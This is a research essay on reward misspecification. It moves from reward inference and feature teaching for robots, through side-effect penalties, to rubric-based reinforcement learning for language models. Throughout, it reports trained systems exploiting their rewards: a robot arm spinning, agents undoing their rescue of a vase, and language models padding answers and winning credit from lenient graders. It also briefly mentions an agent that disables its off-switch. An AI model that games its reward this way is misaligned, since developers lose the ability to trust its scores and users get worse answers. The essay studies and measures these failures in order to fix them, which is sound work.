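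In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply a related method to text written by language models, inferring a reward from a model's outputs rather than from a reward that someone wrote. In their main experiment, they first trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then paired its answers with the original model's and looked for feature weights that would favour the less toxic answers. The features were an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a piece of text.

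The method keeps a range of plausible weights, which narrows as more pairs are added. If the paired answers never differ in some feature, that feature's weight stays as uncertain as it was at the start, like the weight of lava. When the plausible rewards differ on a new prompt, the method flags that the inferred reward may be unreliable there.

Bou and colleagues then trained the original model on the average of the inferred rewards, which reduced its toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. They use the narrowing range as evidence that the data are enough to identify which reward fits. But Mindermann and colleagues' robot also became confident when it was considering the wrong kind of reward, so a narrow range can't show that the embedding captures everything people care about.

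## Does adding features, or penalising all change, remove the exploits?

If a robot breaks a vase because its reward has no term for vases, the obvious fix is to add one. A designer who doesn't trust any feature list could instead let a neural network learn the reward from raw observations. A third option is to subtract reward whenever the robot changes something the reward has no term for.

### Teaching the missing feature

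Bobu and colleagues' feature-teaching method can start when a person pushes a robot arm off its planned path. If the robot has low confidence that its existing features explain the push, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person then guides the arm through several "feature traces", along which the feature, such as closeness to a laptop, falls from its highest value to its lowest. The method doesn't ask for exact values, because people are unreliable at putting numbers on a feature. A neural network φ then learns from pairs of states in each trace, using the model

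P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training raises the probability that the earlier state in each pair has more of the feature. It also pushes the starts of all traces towards one common value and the ends towards another. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, yields 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces yield several thousand. The robot adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain to adjust that weight.

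An expert taught a real robot arm six features this way. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table or from a laptop, but a feature for passing between two objects needed more and was less accurate. Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using a mouse to drag the arm. Their errors were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network.

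The taught features also improved the learned rewards. When the robot knew two features and lacked a third, teaching it the third produced a more accurate reward than training a neural network on demonstrations. This held even when novices taught the feature and an expert gave the demonstrations. When people taught every feature from scratch, the expert's features still helped on the more complex tasks, but the novices' features gave no reliable advantage.

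Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether people can teach a concern they hold only implicitly, and that some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show by moving the robot's arm. The robot also asks for a feature only after someone intervenes, so the owner may lose a vase first.

### Features that nobody thinks to add

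Designers can add only the features that occur to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, point out that people write reward functions based on what they believe the robot can do. Someone who believes that a robot can't jump onto a table has no reason to mention jumping in the reward function.

They also describe a supervisor who confuses a switch that leads to a safe outcome with one that leads to an unsafe outcome. They argue that no reward can both look right to this supervisor and make the robot press the correct switch. That is true if the reward scores which switch the robot presses, but a reward for the safe outcome would satisfy the supervisor and also work for a robot that knows what the switches do. Features that measure outcomes can therefore work despite some mistakes about how a robot will achieve them.

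Language models can suggest more features than a designer would list alone, but in the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, their later revisions mainly adjust weights. Adjusting weights would not correct a robot like the one that hurt a patient while scratching an itch, because its reward had no term for force. A language model may well know that force can injure people, but feedback that contains no information about force would not prompt it to add that term.

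### Learning the reward without a list

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, make a good case for dropping the list of features. Their example is a factory robot that has to attach a chair leg but has no feature for the leg's angle. They use a neural network that scores the robot's states directly and learns to score a person's movement higher than slightly altered versions of it. In simulations and a user study, this method learned tasks more accurately than existing ones, especially when the task was new or unexpected.

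A neural network that learns a reward can use anything in its input, including features that only happened to accompany good behaviour in training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues tested how much damage this does. They used three simulated tasks with known true rewards: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, then used the true reward to label which of two trajectories was better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained an agent on that reward for a million steps.

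| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the failing agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, for instance, the failing agent scored 45.0 and the other agent 3.4.

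The reaching agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning produced speeds far outside the training data, so even a small weight produced a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed.

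Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because its mistake involved an input it needed, the spoon's position. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller distance. If a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth scores −20 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, a spoon 20 cm behind it scores +20. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

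### When raw observations also leave something out

Raw observations can omit things too. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward needed this information.

In the scratching task, the network had every input it needed but still failed to learn what a scratch was. A scratch required contact at the target, limited force and movement away from the previous contact point. More data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs didn't solve the problem. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched, the kind of hand-written feature that learning from raw data was meant to replace.

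When penalised for leaving the training data, the agent still exploited the reward and performed even worse, because the penalty relied on another learned network that it could also exploit. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion" and distinguishes it from a related failure in the policy. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin, even when the reward correctly scored collecting it. Including the correct feature in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to pursue it.

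Reward models for language models face the same difficulty with style, such as the authoritative tone and neat formatting that raters tend to approve of. Length could also cause this problem. Suppose raters want complete answers, and the more complete answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A reward that scored only length would predict 90% of their choices, and a model could raise its reward by padding. Adding pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete would reveal the mistake, but adding more in which the longer one is would not.

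### Penalising what changes

Penalising change spares the designer from listing everything the robot should leave alone. In the recommender example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, holding the unscored attributes fixed was enough to prevent the harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual approach as

reward = specified reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline).

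The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing. The designer also has to choose how to measure deviation from it and how large to make λ.

A penalty that counts every difference from the starting state can treat pushing a box one step the same as wedging it in a corner. A penalty for being unable to return to the start reaches its maximum after a single irreversible action, so a robot that has to break eggs for an omelette gets no further penalty for breaking a vase as well.

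Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead measure how many states the robot has put out of reach. Let reach(x, y) be γⁿ if the fastest route from state x to state y takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. Then

penalty = average over all states y of max(reach(baseline, y) − reach(current, y), 0).

One test of relative reachability used a grid where a box blocks the robot's way to a goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but traps it in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer, but the robot can still push it back. Both moves make the exact starting state unreachable, so a simpler penalty for losing access to that state didn't discourage the shortcut. Relative reachability did, because trapping the box in a corner rules out many more future states.

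### Compared with what?

A poor baseline can create new exploits. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible and would have incurred the penalty.

If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to interfere with the sushi. But it may undo its own work. In a third grid, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

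A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue but can also remove a useful incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it.

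### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change through an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return available under auxiliary reward i after action a in state s. Then

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|.

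The penalty is divided by the total return available after doing nothing, then multiplied by λ. It also applies when the agent becomes better able to achieve the auxiliary goals, because an agent that disables its off-switch gains options it would otherwise have lost.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In a box-pushing grid, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the harmful shortcut. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because many goals depend on the same options. The full method passed all five small tests, which covered the trapped box, a bystander, an off-switch, the rescued vase and interference. Relative reachability passed three and an ordinary learner passed two. Turner and colleagues attribute the advantage over relative reachability to the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains, and they expect that relative reachability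 would pass every test if it used both.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled the method up to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Agents earned rewards for building or removing patterns of cells, and the side-effect score measured how much they disturbed green cells that did not affect the reward. An encoder trained to compress each observation into one number supplied the only auxiliary reward.

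| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

When the researchers replaced the encoder with a random summary of the observation, the penalty did little on three of the tasks, though it still removed about half the side effects on the task with random new cells.

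### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues adds a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. In its simplest form,

extra reward = β × average over future goals of γⁿ,

where n is the number of steps to the goal. Here β sets the importance of future tasks. Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two possible goals, each five steps away. One is to put flowers in the vase and the other is to stand by the door. The average is 0.59 while the vase is whole and 0.30 once it is broken.

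This version also encourages the agent to take the sushi, since someone might later ask for it. The researchers therefore added a baseline, so the agent earns nothing extra for keeping a goal more achievable than it would have been by default. The table shows the average number of harmful acts per episode. The last column is for a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, in which the agent can trap boxes against walls to reach the coins faster.

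| Extra reward | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps box | Traps boxes in coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a neural approximation could handle that puzzle, but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

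### The feature question returns

Each penalty protects the vase only if a broken vase makes a difference to what it measures.

| Method | What it averages over | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States | Which differences make two states distinct |
| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary rewards | Which goals to preserve |
| Future tasks | Possible goals | How likely each goal is |

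Suppose a robot describes a room by whether the vase is whole and whether the floor has a permanent scratch. If travel time doesn't matter, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, because half of all states can no longer be reached. Scratching the floor gets the same penalty. If the description leaves out the vase, breaking it gets no penalty.

Lindner and colleagues give an example in which the penalty measures the wrong kind of change. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one process releases 1 kg of poison and another releases 5 kg of oxygen for the same output, the system chooses the process that releases poison. Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't change that choice and only makes the system more likely to shut the plant down.

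A designer could give toxic waste a higher weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights for states, or the probabilities of future tasks, from human feedback. But this brings back the problems of learning a reward from people. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility preservation can express which changes are bad, but that designers can misspecify them too.

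The designer still has less to specify than before. Random goals protected the box in Turner and colleagues' grid without anyone writing a rule about boxes. A state description can also include a vase without anyone deciding how much it is worth.

### Setting the size of the penalty

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the agent causes the harm despite the penalty, and if λ is too large, the agent does nothing. In the grids of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, reaching the goal earns 1 point but ends the episode, so every auxiliary goal becomes unattainable and the scaled penalty equals λ. The agent therefore gains 1 − λ by reaching the goal, and never does so when λ is above 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ in steps could go directly from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one.

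*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. It also replaces the auxiliary returns with any scoring function the designer chooses. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they leave out.

### Can a rough measure prevent the worst harms?

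Defenders of these penalties don't need a measure that captures everything people value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli treat reward design as a process of repeated correction. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, it wastes some time and its designers can fix the reward, but fixing the reward won't bring back expensive equipment that the robot has destroyed. Such serious damage interferes with many goals at once, so even a crude sample of goals may be enough to detect it. They conclude that misspecification may be inevitable, "but it need not be disastrous".

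How well this works depends on how the measure treats large harms. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, and travel time doesn't matter. For attainable utility preservation, suppose that each auxiliary reward gives every combination of whole and broken vases a random value between 0 and 1, and that the agent can collect the highest value still within reach. The average penalties, before multiplying by λ, are then:

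| Vases broken | Relative reachability | Attainable utility with random goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

Under relative reachability, a task important enough to justify breaking one vase needs to be only about twice as important to justify breaking all ten. With random goals, the penalty for breaking the first vase is tiny, but the penalty for destroying everything is about 500 times as large. Random goals therefore fit the defenders' argument better, at least in this room, though they would do little to protect a single vase.

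The experiments are also biased towards the penalties, because nearly all the experiments define harm as a change to something in the environment. The SafeLife score, for example, counts disturbed green cells. If a robot hurts a patient without causing lasting injury, every later task may remain as achievable as before, so these penalties could miss the harm completely.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a high value on a rough measure as a reason to ask for feedback, as well as subtracting the penalty. A cup robot that noticed it was about to put many states out of reach could stop in front of the vase and ask its owner, even if its reward had no term for vases. The owner could teach it the missing feature before the vase broke.

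## What happens when the features are the items of a grading rubric?

Developers can't check medical advice against an answer key as they can a sum. To train language models on tasks without an answer key, many developers now write a new rubric for each question, and the rubric's items are the features of the reward function.

### From checklist to reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to each prompt without seeing the rubric. A grader marks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted sum of those marks is the answer's reward. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards for their prompt more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

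*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the company Scale AI, gives a formula that allows for unwanted properties as well as wanted ones. Let gₖ be the mark for criterion k and wₖ its weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something unwanted. Then

reward = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights] / Σ |wₖ|.

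Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The reward is linear and its features are the marks, so two answers with the same marks earn the same reward, whatever else they contain.

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe first dose is about 150. The table applies shortened versions of the criteria to two made-up answers. Answer A calculates the 780 units and recommends giving all of them. Answer B omits the calculation and recommends giving about 150 units, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

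| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognises severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 1 | 0 |
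| Reward | | 10/23 = 0.43 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The safe answer and one that recommends five times the safe dose receive the same reward. In its experiments, *Rubrics as Rewards* set the weights by category instead, with 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With those weights, B leads by 0.49 to 0.38.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

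Rubrics for language models were first used for evaluation. HealthBench, for example, tests models on 5,000 medical conversations using criteria written by physicians. In July 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used such criteria as the reward. It reported HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than those from training on a grader's overall rating from 1 to 10. Applying one generic list of criteria to every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

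By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had described rubric-based reinforcement learning as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among its uses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds agents and models that handle images. Developers also use rubrics where an answer key exists. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some mathematics rubrics penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

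### Nine things to include and one to avoid

Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine content criteria and one point for making no false claims. An answer that meets five of the content criteria and makes no false claims scores (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. An answer that meets eight but makes a false claim scores 8/10 = 0.8, so training favours the answer with the false claim.

To reverse this, the criterion against false claims would have to carry more weight than three items. That criterion is also all or nothing, so a second false claim doesn't lower the score further. If each added item has a one-in-ten chance of introducing an error, going from five items to eight adds 3 points before division and loses only 0.27 on average (1 − 0.9³). Irrelevant padding doesn't lower the score, because no criterion covers it.

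The policy can gain reward in two ways without improving its answers. It can exploit a misread criterion, which the grader marks as met when it isn't. It can also exploit a missing criterion, by doing harm that the rubric doesn't penalise. A better grader reduces the first problem but not the second, because it marks only the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two problems.

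### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

For comparison, a panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

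Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited on 300 test prompts. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field | Grader | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
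| Science | Weak | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes these figures conservative. But the share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the number of errors doesn't. For example, if 39 of every 100 new credits are wrong and the genuine ones then fall from 61 to 21, the share rises from 39% to 65%. This may explain part of the increase, because the panel's scores for the weak-grader policies levelled off during training. But Mahmoud and colleagues also found more wrongly credited criteria as training went on. The share also rose by about 25 percentage points in the larger models, which had 14 and 32 billion parameters.

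On HealthBench, an outside check on the medical policies, the untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. By this measure, training with the weak grader still helped, but the later steps undid part of the gain while the training reward kept rising.

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and used language models to sort them by type of mistake. The examples below are invented for the bicarbonate question.

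| Grading error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks the answer to state the formula and apply it, and the answer only states it |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had said it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the first dose is partial, and the answer gives the dose without a reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the risk of overcorrection, and the answer mentions "side effects" |

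The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy could get more of the errors that the grader already made, so it didn't need to find a new exploit.

### Other evidence of misread criteria

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found the same divergence with a different model, Qwen3-8B, and a different panel. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

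They also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of the answers may never have contained the required content. Those cases would inflate these figures as a measure of how graders respond to deletion, but the original credit would also have been a grading error.

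Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model with one grader and evaluated it with a stronger one. The training grader's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In the science experiments, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The pattern appeared in models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

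These studies observe errors that graders already make. Wang and colleagues instead planted a known error by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had some irrelevant property, such as praising itself or using certain words. The policy learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight combinations of property and task. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the property was too rare for the policy to find in time. The policy learned sooner when good answers already tended to have the property. It learned to exploit one bonus by step 68 and another only at step 478.

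### Better marks, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at what problems remained when the grader was strong. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers on 500 prompts. When the same three frontier models judged the answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

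The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Grader quality still mattered. Policies trained with the weak grader lost more than twice as much overall quality in medicine, and about five times as much in science, as those trained with the strong grader. But even the best of the four policies, trained on science with the strong grader, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model.

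A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, and found that inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. These rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

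The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answers contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion that were false hardly changed. This resembles the example with nine items, where the policy keeps adding to its answer and each addition brings roughly the same risk of error.

Adding more is also a sensible way to guess at a hidden rubric. When the researchers put the rubric in the untrained model's instructions, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the rubric, training with the weak grader never raised the medical policy above 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most criteria, so much of the difficulty was knowing which ones would apply.

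### How far to trust the judges without a rubric

The judges without a rubric also had instructions that listed the five qualities in the table. They were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors rather than their proportion, so a longer answer was likely to lose marks. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they mean that the experiment compared two lists of features rather than comparing one list with an unbiased measure of quality.

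Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their reference panel is made up of models, which may share blind spots with the graders. They compared the panel's judgments on individual criteria with those of medical and science experts and found agreement in the range reported between human experts. That comparison didn't cover overall preferences, so it doesn't show whether doctors would also have preferred the original model.

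The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, and judges without one preferred the original on 57%. A likely reason the judges without a rubric objected less is that the trained model's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original's on these prompts, compared with nearly three times on the others. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoidance, but this can't explain the weaker objection, because these judges never saw the rubrics and the policy had trained on RubricHub's.

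### Why mistakes are harder to list

A reference answer contains most of what a good answer should include. A language model can turn each of its statements into a criterion, and a grader can then look for a matching statement. But no document lists the mistakes a policy will make. For the bicarbonate question, 150 units is about right, but an answer can give the wrong dose, name the wrong drug, cite an invented guideline or include a page of irrelevant advice.

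A single criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many mistakes at once. But the grader has to check every claim against its own knowledge, and long answers contain more claims to check. The policy's mistakes also change during training, so a rubric written beforehand may cover the original model's mistakes but miss the ones that develop later.

*Rubrics as Rewards* found that removing the pitfall criteria from its rubrics left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. The paper suggests that language models write weak pitfall criteria because writing good ones requires predicting the most common or serious failures. For example, the one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric largely repeats an earlier criterion in negative form. But HealthBench may be a poor test of whether better pitfalls would improve answers, because it puts about three-quarters of its weight on inclusion.

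### Do other experiments agree?

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also call the link between unbalanced rubrics and worse answers correlational, because they didn't retrain the model on rubrics with more avoidance criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical experiment three times with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The policy's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer made the right decision for the user. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

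The study also had two judges compare answers without a rubric, and it covered more kinds of task. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In the medical experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, each of the three judges separately favoured the original model. That result holds up, but it doesn't extend to every task. In writing, which had two judges, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. In science the judges split, which shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge.

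Human experts have also preferred a rubric-trained model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research, using rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and found them more thorough. But they preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility, where unnecessary steps counted against a plan.

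Several choices may have kept the damage small. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Plans over 750 words lost reward. Goel and colleagues also used the version of the model from step 100, because after about step 120 the training grader's scores kept rising while a stronger grader's scores began to diverge from them.

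Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow detailed instructions, using about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. The model's rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. Results on following instructions vary. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview, an open model trained on rubrics, improved on several open-ended writing tests but got worse at following instructions.

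*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the medical decline mainly to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Criteria for content were present, but ones that were easy to meet could outweigh the one that mattered, as in the bicarbonate example.

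Another edit, which added an unnecessary, high-risk medical test, left the reward almost unchanged because no criterion forbade it. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the marks were combined, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. This recovered about a third of the loss, so the weighted sum matters, but the policy still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

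## Can a better grader or a different scoring rule repair a rubric?

Researchers disagree about why training on a rubric can raise a model's score while making its answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to missing criteria. The rubrics it studied rarely penalized errors, padding or irrelevant material, so the model lost little by adding them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer miss an essential criterion and make up the points by meeting several easy ones. Fixing the first problem requires finding and adding the missing criteria, while a different scoring rule could fix the second using the existing criteria.

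### What a better grader can fix

A better grader gives less credit for criteria that an answer hasn't met, but each further improvement helps less. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in that paper's medical experiments, already agreed with the panel of frontier models on 92.1% of criteria. Using GPT-5 instead would have raised agreement only to 92.6%.

Developers who can't afford a strong grader may still be able to tell when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure called the self-internalization gap. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers from the question alone. The gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric rewards without being shown the rubric. With a weak grader, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of when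 the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising until almost the end of training.

But the measure can't detect a missing criterion. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until training ended, yet judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can distort the total reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers graders that give each criterion a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose two criteria have equal weights, and a grader gives 0.9 when an answer meets the first and 0.1 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. The grader judges both correctly, but the first criterion affects the reward four times as much.

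### The medical experiment and its controls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the weighted sum by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, most with 20 to 30 criteria each. It then scores the model's answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. Coverage uses the criteria written for each question, while appropriateness uses a separate set agreed on by physicians. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.62 on a test of agreement with physicians' judgements, close to the average physician's 0.65.

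Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The researchers then kept the sum and changed other parts of the training.

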